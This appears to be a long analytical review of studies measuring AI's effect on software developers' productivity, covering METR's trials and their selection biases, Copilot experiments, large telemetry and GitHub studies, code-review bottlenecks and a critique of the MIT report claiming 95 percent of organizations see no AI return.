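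The programmers also had nothing to compare their times with. They did each task only once, and their forecasts were often far off even without AI. One of Denicola's no-AI tasks took 90 minutes when he had expected 60, and another took six minutes when he had expected 20. When an AI-allowed task overran, a programmer would naturally conclude that it was harder than it had looked. This may be the most important reason, because it would apply even to someone with a perfect memory who took no pleasure in using AI. The measured result changed the mind of at least one participant, Philipp Burckhardt, who according to Fortune wrote afterwards that AI might have hampered him.

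People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with the web-server experiment, in which programmers using AI estimated their gain at about 35 percent, when the measured gain was 56 percent. People in both trials reported a moderate gain, although the measured effects went in opposite directions. Two trials are too few to establish a pattern, but people may be reporting a general impression that AI helps somewhat, which has little to do with how long their work actually took.

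In the wider research, self-reports tend to be more favorable than objective measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found considerably more neutral and negative results among objective measurements than among perceived ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports the highest figures from self-reports and vendor claims and the lowest from independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes.

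### The learning-curve objection

Many critics thought the programmers were slower because they hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison (2025) pointed out that more than half of them were new to Cursor. He suspected that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that most of the participants were still at the bottom of it during the trial.

His best evidence was the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who needed roughly 25 percent less time with AI. Becker and colleagues had grouped the tasks by how many hours of experience the programmer had at the time, including hours gained during the trial, and up to 50 hours, more experience made no clear difference. The story spread quickly, sometimes with a bigger number. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* gave the gain as 38 percent, the figure that The Decoder reports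 for Anthony.

After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the group reduced the estimated saving from about 25 percent to about zero. Becker and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but they left the original chart, which shows the 25 percent saving, unchanged so that they would treat every developer's answers the same way.

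The correction removes the best evidence for the learning curve but doesn't refute it. Two developers, one fast and one slow, are too few to show what 100 hours of practice does for people in general.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied to Willison before the correction. He said inexperience couldn't explain why METR's result was different, because some earlier studies had found time savings among people with no more experience of their tools. Nearly all the participants had experience with prompting, which outside reviewers had considered the important skill before anyone knew the result. Most had also used Visual Studio Code, the editor on which Cursor is based. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight of each person's AI-allowed tasks, which is evidence against a quick learning effect.

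Rush conceded that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provided little evidence about them. But heavy users may have become worse at programming without AI, so testing them could make AI appear to save more time even if it were no better. Rush thought that many factors had contributed to the slowdown and warned against singling one out. Willison agreed but still singled out the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code.

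### Sixteen maintainers who knew what was being tested

Unlike patients in most drug trials, the developers knew which condition they were in, and knowing whether they could use AI could have changed how they worked. Several said the experiment had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Those who described themselves as experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, were slowed more than those who used it normally, but the difference is too uncertain to be conclusive. Developers might also have worked harder without AI. The recordings confirm how long they worked, but not how hard they tried. METR's main defense is that it told developers to use AI only as much as they thought would make them productive, and that they expected AI to help.

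The small sample limits what the study can show about other programmers more than what it can show about the participants. Because METR randomized each task separately, it had 246 observations for estimating AI's effect on the participants' work. For estimating the effect on other programmers, it had only 16 people, whom it had not chosen at random. This is also why statisticians can disagree about the confidence interval. A method that treats the 16 as a random sample of programmers has to account for chance in who was selected, while METR's main method does not.

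Anthony looked through the participants' public work and rejected some critics' suggestion that they were poor developers, saying that people confuse skill at prompting with skill at engineering. It is fairer to object that AI is least likely to help maintainers of mature projects. METR chose them deliberately, because earlier research had found that less experienced workers tend to gain more from AI and had paid less attention to experts. *Vibe Coding* likewise places the gains mainly among inexperienced developers and new projects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, calls METR's trial the closest approximation to realistic conditions but notes its small size. Because of METR's choice of participants, the trial is more informative about skilled work on established software than about a beginner building a first app.

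The most worrying bias concerns the people and tasks that never entered the trial. Developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to join because they would have had to give it up for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this while METR was recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join a future trial for this reason. Another had held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. Random assignment could not correct for these omissions, because it applied only to the tasks that participants submitted.

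## The repeat of the trial in late 2025 and its selection problem

METR began a second trial in August 2025, but this time many developers stayed away because they were reluctant to work without AI. One developer from the original group said they wanted to provide new data, "but also I really like using AI!"

METR repeated the trial to see how AI's effect on experienced programmers was changing. During 2025, many open-source developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR has data on more than 800 of their tasks from 143 projects. Some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomized each task separately, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

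### An uncertain time saving

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for the returning developers and the new recruits.

| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

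A task that takes a returning developer an hour without AI would take about 49 minutes with AI, with an interval from 37 to 65 minutes. For a new recruit, it would take about 58 minutes, with an interval from 51 to 65. Both intervals include 60 minutes, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The returning developers' interval barely overlaps with the first trial's, so AI's effect on their work probably improved, provided the ten who came back were typical of the original 16. The small saving among the new recruits is more surprising, because they had more small, new projects, where AI should help more if METR's explanation of the first trial is right. But the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, since the new recruits' interval lies entirely inside the returning developers' interval.

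Posts on social media claimed that METR had now found an 18 percent productivity boost. The blogger Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. The figure comes from ten people, its confidence interval includes a slowdown, and METR considers the data behind it unreliable. Bowley slightly overstates the selection problem when he writes that developers now won't work without AI, because METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

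Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI tools were speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The more cautious wording fits the data better, because both intervals include zero and the first trial showed that participants' impressions can be far from the measured times.

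### Missing people and missing tasks

Some developers stayed out of the second trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined told METR that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, but METR does not know what share of tasks is missing. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

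Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 54 minutes each, a saving of 10 percent, and the other two to 24 minutes each, a saving of 60 percent. All ten together take 480 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, METR sees only the other eight and measures a saving of 10 percent. A larger trial would not fix this, because it would only estimate the 10 percent more precisely.

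The error can also grow as AI improves. If a new model saves 90 percent on the two withheld tasks instead of 60, the true saving rises to 26 percent, but the trial still measures 10 percent. The same arithmetic applies if the two developers who gain most decline to take part and the other eight participate.

The work missing from the trial makes the estimate too low only if AI would have saved more time on that work than on the work included. METR infers that it would have from what developers expected. In the first trial, developers overestimated the benefit of AI, but their forecasts gave some idea of which tasks suit it.

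People may also refuse to work without AI for reasons other than speed. Someone who likes using it does not necessarily save more time than anyone else. One developer in the second trial compared programming without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is slower, but it is also more tiring. If developers stayed out of the trial mainly because they find AI pleasant to use, their absence distorts the result much less than if they stayed out because it saves them days of work.

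The pay cut probably lowered the estimate too. A developer who expects to lose many hours by working without AI has less reason to take part for $50 an hour than for $150. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason more developers refused, but because it changed the pay at the same time, nobody can tell how many would have refused at the old rate.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish make work without AI look faster than it is, and the measured time saving from AI is again too small.

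Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent checking on the agent would make it look faster. The trial timed each task separately, so it would miss gains from working on several tasks at once. A developer who supervises three agents may finish three tasks in an afternoon even if each takes as long as it would have by hand.

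Two of the problems could make AI look better than it was. Some developers reported that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. The time saved understates the benefit if AI led them to write more tests and documentation, but overstates it if AI led to worse code. Developers also chose different kinds of tasks to suit their agents, and an hour saved on these tasks may be worth less than an hour saved on their old work. METR concludes that its estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect, which seems right for the time saved but less certain for the value of the work.

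### How unevenly AI helped

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used data published by METR to look for groups of tasks and developers that gained more from AI than others. TFD estimated that AI cut completion time by 6 percent across the whole sample. The estimated cut was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. For the developer who gained most, it was 25 percent.

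These differences support METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate. But TFD first tried other ways of dividing the tasks and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 5 and 12 percent may be mostly due to chance.

TFD then makes a rough estimate of what a trial without selection might have found. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks gain about 7 percentage points more than the observed ones, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained most. The estimate therefore averages the whole-sample figure of 6 percent with the top developer's 25 percent, then adds 3.5 points because half of the tasks gain the extra 7. These rounded figures give about 19 percent, and TFD reports 20 percent.

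TFD uses values that favour a large saving, and says the result is not a best guess. The calculation cannot correct for selection because nobody has data on the missing work. If TFD's assumptions are as generous as they look, selection alone would not turn this trial's modest saving into a doubling of speed, unless the developers who stayed away gained far more than anyone who took part.

### Faster work and more valuable work

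Even a perfect measurement of time wouldn't show how much more useful work people do with AI, because they change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

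There are two ways to calculate how much faster the engineer has become. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, and by that measure the engineer is 1.5 times as fast. The increase in value lies between these figures if the engineer divides the time sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each task:

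speedup on old tasks ≤ increase in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

For example, if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41. The range widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

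METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. This saves a lot of time, but the project may hardly need a dashboard.

Programmers in METR's trials chose their tasks without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI. METR thinks the mix of tasks therefore fell somewhere between what they would choose without AI and what they would choose with it, which makes it hard to work out AI's value from even an unbiased result.

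### Ways around the no-AI condition

In its February post, METR proposed several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also assign each person, rather than each task, to AI or no AI, which would give participants less reason to withhold particular tasks. But people in the no-AI group would have to give up AI completely, more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. If METR gave everyone a fixed task, nobody could hold back the work that suits AI best. METR also planned to make more use of surveys, records of how people use AI, and tests of agents working alone.

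METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work. The ratio of this estimated time to the time the staff spent ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and sometimes for work they would otherwise skip. The model's estimates were also typically higher than those of people who judged the same work. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, which supports the suspicion that METR's trials miss gains from parallel work.

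In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, directly about the value of their work. The median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The median reported speedup was 3 times. On one of the value questions, the medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

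METR doubts that the true gains are this large. Its first trial was under way in March 2025, and the programmers in it believed AI was giving them a gain of about the same size as the survey's 1.3 while it was slowing them down. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff know about the perception gap and correct for it, but they may correct too much. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

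The sample is another weakness. METR found many respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which would be consistent with a large productivity gain. But METR had a language model guess the salaries, and the answers varied so much that some people offered more than their whole pay. METR (2026) had itself objected to the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that an Anthropic risk report partly relied on.

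By the end of November 2026, METR had not listed a third trial of the same kind among its research notes (collected in Spanish translation in METR's *Notas de investigación*). However, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training an AI model, and METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

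Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so METR avoided the main reason for refusals. Unlike the earlier trials, however, the pilot cannot measure the gain over working without AI. It can show only that one model helps more than another on one task.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued in July that AI had more than doubled the research output of Anthropic's staff, based on how much code they were merging, though others at METR disagreed. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and that AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration.

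This conclusion is about how fast models improve, which METR's programmer trials did not measure. It also rests on a comparison between two periods, with no group working without AI, and METR found the staff's own reports of large gains "challenging to interpret". Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

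## Other measurements of AI's effect on software work

Before METR published its first trial, several experiments had found that AI made programmers faster or more productive. The experts who expected METR to find a large time saving had some evidence for that, but it came from different people and different kinds of work than METR studied. Researchers have since measured AI's effect on far more developers, mostly by counting what they produce.

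### Experiments before METR's

The largest gain came from the web-server experiment that METR cites. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues describe hiring 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. They randomly assigned some of the freelancers to use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The server only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a reply, and a programmer was done when it passed 12 automated tests. Pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes.

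Freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes for those without it. The confidence interval for the reduction was 21 to 89 percent. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. GitHub sells Copilot, and three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, which was to add a message-logging service to existing software (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to edit ten files with 474 lines of code that they had not seen before. The researchers expected this to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. Engineers randomly assigned to use three AI features, including autocomplete, took about 21 percent less time than the others. The researchers, who all worked for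 Google, call their confidence interval large and warn that the effect may not carry over to other tools or later dates.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. It combined trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, each company gave Copilot to a random selection of its developers before the rest. Those who used it submitted 26 percent more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

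Many developers who were offered Copilot did not take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who had not, rather than users with non-users, because developers who chose to use it may already have been more productive. They then divided the difference in output by the difference in use. For example, if the offer raised a group's output by 10 percent and its share of users by 40 percentage points, the users' output must have risen by 25 percent, provided the offer had no effect on the others.

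This division keeps the benefit of randomization but magnifies the noise. The separate estimates are 27 percent for Microsoft, 18 percent for Accenture and 54 percent for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. That trial's estimate is a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error nearly as large, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent.

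All of these results are compatible with METR's slowdown. The freelancers and the Google engineers worked on code that was new to them, while METR's participants had maintained their projects for years and had little to look up. Timing on the set tasks stopped once the code worked, whereas METR also counted the time spent on corrections after review. At Microsoft, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, and METR recruited almost none. METR's participants also had much newer models than the developers in the Microsoft and Accenture trials, so better tools can't explain the difference.

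### Time on a task and counts of code changes

Cui and colleagues' result looks similar to Google's. If developers submit 26 percent more pull requests in the same hours, each one takes 21 percent less time on average. This comparison is valid only if the average pull request contains as much useful work as before.

Developers can increase the number of pull requests without achieving more by splitting the same work into smaller ones. The number also rises if they work extra days or choose easier tasks. A bug introduced by AI can make AI look more productive, because the fix adds another pull request.

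Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request probably stays fairly stable within an organization, because colleagues share habits about what to include. That is plausible for the autocomplete tool they studied, but less so for later agents that write and submit a whole pull request. Some of their other counts are harder to interpret. Developers with Copilot compiled their code 38 percent more often, which may mean that they got more done or that they accepted suggestions and ran the code to test them. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17 percent.

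Counts have advantages over timing. They include the gains from running several agents at once, which METR's trials miss, and they don't require anyone to give up AI for half of their tasks. They also cover work that people would not have started without AI, although they can't show whether that work was worth doing.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a model to recognize AI-written functions in over 30 million sets of changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. If people had kept writing as much code as before, total output would have risen by 41 percent. But in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), they estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Most of the AI's code apparently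 replaced code that people would have written themselves.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's code each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's telemetry to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

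AI may not have caused all of this, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

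By this method, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The 1.46 estimate depends on the assumption that heavy use causes high output, but productive developers may also use AI more. He and colleagues also estimated the average effect since adoption, without accounting for how heavily developers used AI, and got increases of about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. They are much more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase.

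The company had made pull requests a target, so its developers had a reason to inflate the number. He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting the same work into more pull requests would have shrunk it. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. This makes simple gaming unlikely, but AI tends to write longer code, so a longer pull request doesn't necessarily achieve more. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the added code.

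Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company didn't limit AI tool use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Developers' output rose by 44 percent after they adopted AI in projects created since 2022, but by 12 percent in older projects, which is not clearly different from zero. He and colleagues consider this consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects. The result supports METR's explanation that AI helps less with old, complicated code, but the estimate for older projects is a small gain rather than a slowdown, and these developers had later models than METR's first participants.

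### From lines of code to released software

A company can merge twice as many pull requests without giving its customers twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that people can install. They combined public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

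The increases below are for developers who use autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more commits.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

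The widely reported 180 percent increase in coding activity refers to commits. It is the sum of separate estimates of 36 percent for autocomplete, 109 percent for supervised agents and 34 percent for autonomous agents. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues did not observe the full increase in any one group.

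The 180 percent figure also weights occasional programmers as heavily as busy ones. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise only 11 percent. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active, so the total amount of code probably grew by much less than 180 percent.

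The 30 percent figure for releases is even less certain. It leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, and it comes from the minority of developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI. Among developers who adopted supervised agents, releases rose 29 percent for Claude Code users and hardly at all for OpenAI Codex users.

People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to do a lot of programming, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, raised commits by 23 percent. Even if Docker's entire effect came from the timing of adoption, most of the effect of AI agents on commits would remain. At every other stage, including releases, the two products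 had much smaller effects than the AI tools.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI could save money without affecting downloads.

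The two large studies disagree somewhat about why AI's effect grows over time. He and colleagues emphasize accumulated use, though they could not separate it from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on these users' commits was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that the main cause is better models rather than practice, which weakens the objection that METR's first participants were slow mainly because they were still learning.

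### Comparing the kinds of study

| Kind of study | What it measures | Result with AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a set task (Peng and colleagues; Paradis and colleagues) | Time until the code works | 56% and 21% less time | Work on familiar code, and later review |
| Trial with developers' own tasks (METR's first) | Time on tasks listed in advance | 19% more time | Tasks and people that stay out |
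| Trial that randomizes access to a tool (Cui and colleagues) | Pull requests per week | 26% more | Changes in what a pull request contains |
| Telemetry from one company (He and colleagues) | Pull requests per month | 2.09 times as many, of which AI explains about 1.46 times | The value of the code, and conditions at other companies |
| Activity on GitHub (Demirer and colleagues) | Output from lines of code to releases | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | Most private software |

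The largest estimates come from studies without randomization, in which people chose whether and how much to use AI. These studies also cover the newest tools, so their higher estimates could reflect better AI, weaker methods or both. METR's second trial could have helped settle this, but too many developers refused to work without AI.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from 2.8 times the commits to 1.3 times the releases to bottlenecks, the steps that still depend on people. Suppose coding takes up a fifth of a 40-hour week and AI halves the coding time. The same work then takes 36 hours. In the earlier formula, 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*), *s*, coding's share of the work, is 0.2 and *k*, the speedup in coding, is 2, so the developer works about 1.11 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the developer would work 1.25 times as fast. A developer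 who codes for half the week would work 1.33 times as fast if AI halved the coding time, and twice as fast if coding took no time.

This formula assumes that the developer can spend the saved hours on the remaining steps. That may be impossible if those steps belong to someone else, such as the colleague who reviews the code. Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula in which the human work at the later stage stays fixed:

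increase in output = [θ · *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *A* is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage, such as writing code.
- θ describes how much the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.2, then 1 percent more code yields about 0.2 percent more finished work.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. Below 1, the gain has a ceiling however much code the AI writes.

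When σ is 0.5, this becomes the simpler formula, with θ in place of *s* and *A* in place of *k*. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is only 0.25. With that estimate and a θ of 0.2, doubling the amount of code raises output by 7 percent instead of 11, and unlimited code would raise it by at most 8 percent.

Demirer and colleagues derived their estimate of σ from the same decline across stages that it is supposed to explain, so it is not independent evidence for bottlenecks. They note that the decline could also be due to AI writing wordier code. That would inflate the number of lines far more than the number of releases, even if nobody were waiting for a reviewer. Wordiness probably explains much of the 17-fold increase in lines, but it is a less convincing explanation for why pull requests grew so much more than releases.

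### Code review as a limit

He and colleagues directly observed a bottleneck in code review. At their company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

The company handled the extra pull requests partly with more human review, but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had 310 in April 2026, and no person reviewed about 100 of those. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many pull requests without commenting as before.

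AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company's target reflected none of this, as it counted a pull request the same way whether or not a person had read it.

AI review may relieve people of some code review work, but it also creates more. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found that 89 percent of developers said they check whether the AI's comments on code they review are valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. The interviews suggest that developers often use AI review because they already have too much to review.

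The shift to AI review did not cause a visible collapse in quality at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures mostly capture mistakes that someone notices within days or weeks. If AI makes the code harder to understand, the problems will appear later, when a developer has to change a part that nobody has read.

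## The MIT report that said 95 percent of organizations got no return

Demirer and colleagues found that a large increase in code led to a much smaller increase in released software. Whether companies make money from AI is a separate question, and the best-known answer in 2025 was that hardly any did. In July, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that businesses had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Their 26-page report had MIT's name on the cover. In August the business press turned the claim into "95 percent of AI pilots fail", and technology shares fell. Neither version follows from the report's figures.

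### Who answered the questions

The report came from Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), which grew out of the MIT Media Lab. NANDA develops technical standards that would let AI agents from different makers find each other and work together. The lead author, Aditya Challapally, worked at Microsoft and contributed research to NANDA. The other authors were Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor; Pradyumna Chari, an MIT postdoctoral researcher; and Chris Pease, an entrepreneur.

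Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They labelled the findings "preliminary". The only reviewer they name, Chari, is also one of the authors.

None of these samples was random. Companies like to announce their successes, and leaders who go to industry conferences may be unusually interested in AI or unusually worried about it. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the organizations willing to talk to them may have been more experimental or more cautious than the rest. They don't name the organizations, break them down by size or industry, or explain how they chose the 300 initiatives.

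Many readers saw larger figures than the report's own 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Estrada's Fortune article, *MIT report* (2025), which made the claim famous, described 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. It includes an interview with Challapally but doesn't explain where these figures came from. *What Percentage Of AI Projects Fail?* (Sanford, 2025) repeated them in the magazine SUCCESS. A day after Estrada's article, Fortune published *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), which gave the report's own figures. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Fortune never corrected the larger ones.

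### Five of 100 organizations, or five of 20

The 95 percent figure seems to come from a chart that follows organizations through three stages. The chart separates general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, from task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for one kind of work, such as analysing contracts. The first three rows below are from the chart, and the last is the third row divided by the second.

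| Share of organizations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes among those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

Of every 100 organizations, 60 looked into task-specific tools, 20 tried one in a pilot, and 5 succeeded. The other 95 include 80 that never ran a pilot. Among the 20 that did, the success rate was 25 percent. Wiblin compares the 95 percent figure to a claim that 95 percent of people on a dating app have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date.

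This calculation assumes that all three percentages are shares of the same group. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the chart doesn't say so. The 5 percent could be a share of the organizations that ran pilots, in which case 95 percent of those would have failed. But if each stage were a share of the one before it, only 0.6 percent of organizations would have succeeded (60 percent × 20 percent × 5 percent), which is less than one organization out of 52. Challapally and colleagues also treat the chatbot figures as shares of the same group when they report that about 83 percent of chatbot pilots led to implementation. The chart's figures give 80 percent, and the difference may be due to rounding. They didn't do the same division for task-specific tools, and on the same page they describe the result for those tools as a "95% failure rate for enterprise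 AI solutions".

So one sentence of the report does support what journalists wrote about a 95 percent failure rate, but the report uses the 5 percent figure for several different things. In the summary, it is the share of "integrated AI pilots" that are "extracting millions in value". Later it is the share of custom tools that reach production, and in a list of myths about AI it is the share of large companies that have built AI tools into their work at scale. The chart supports at most a statement about organizations.

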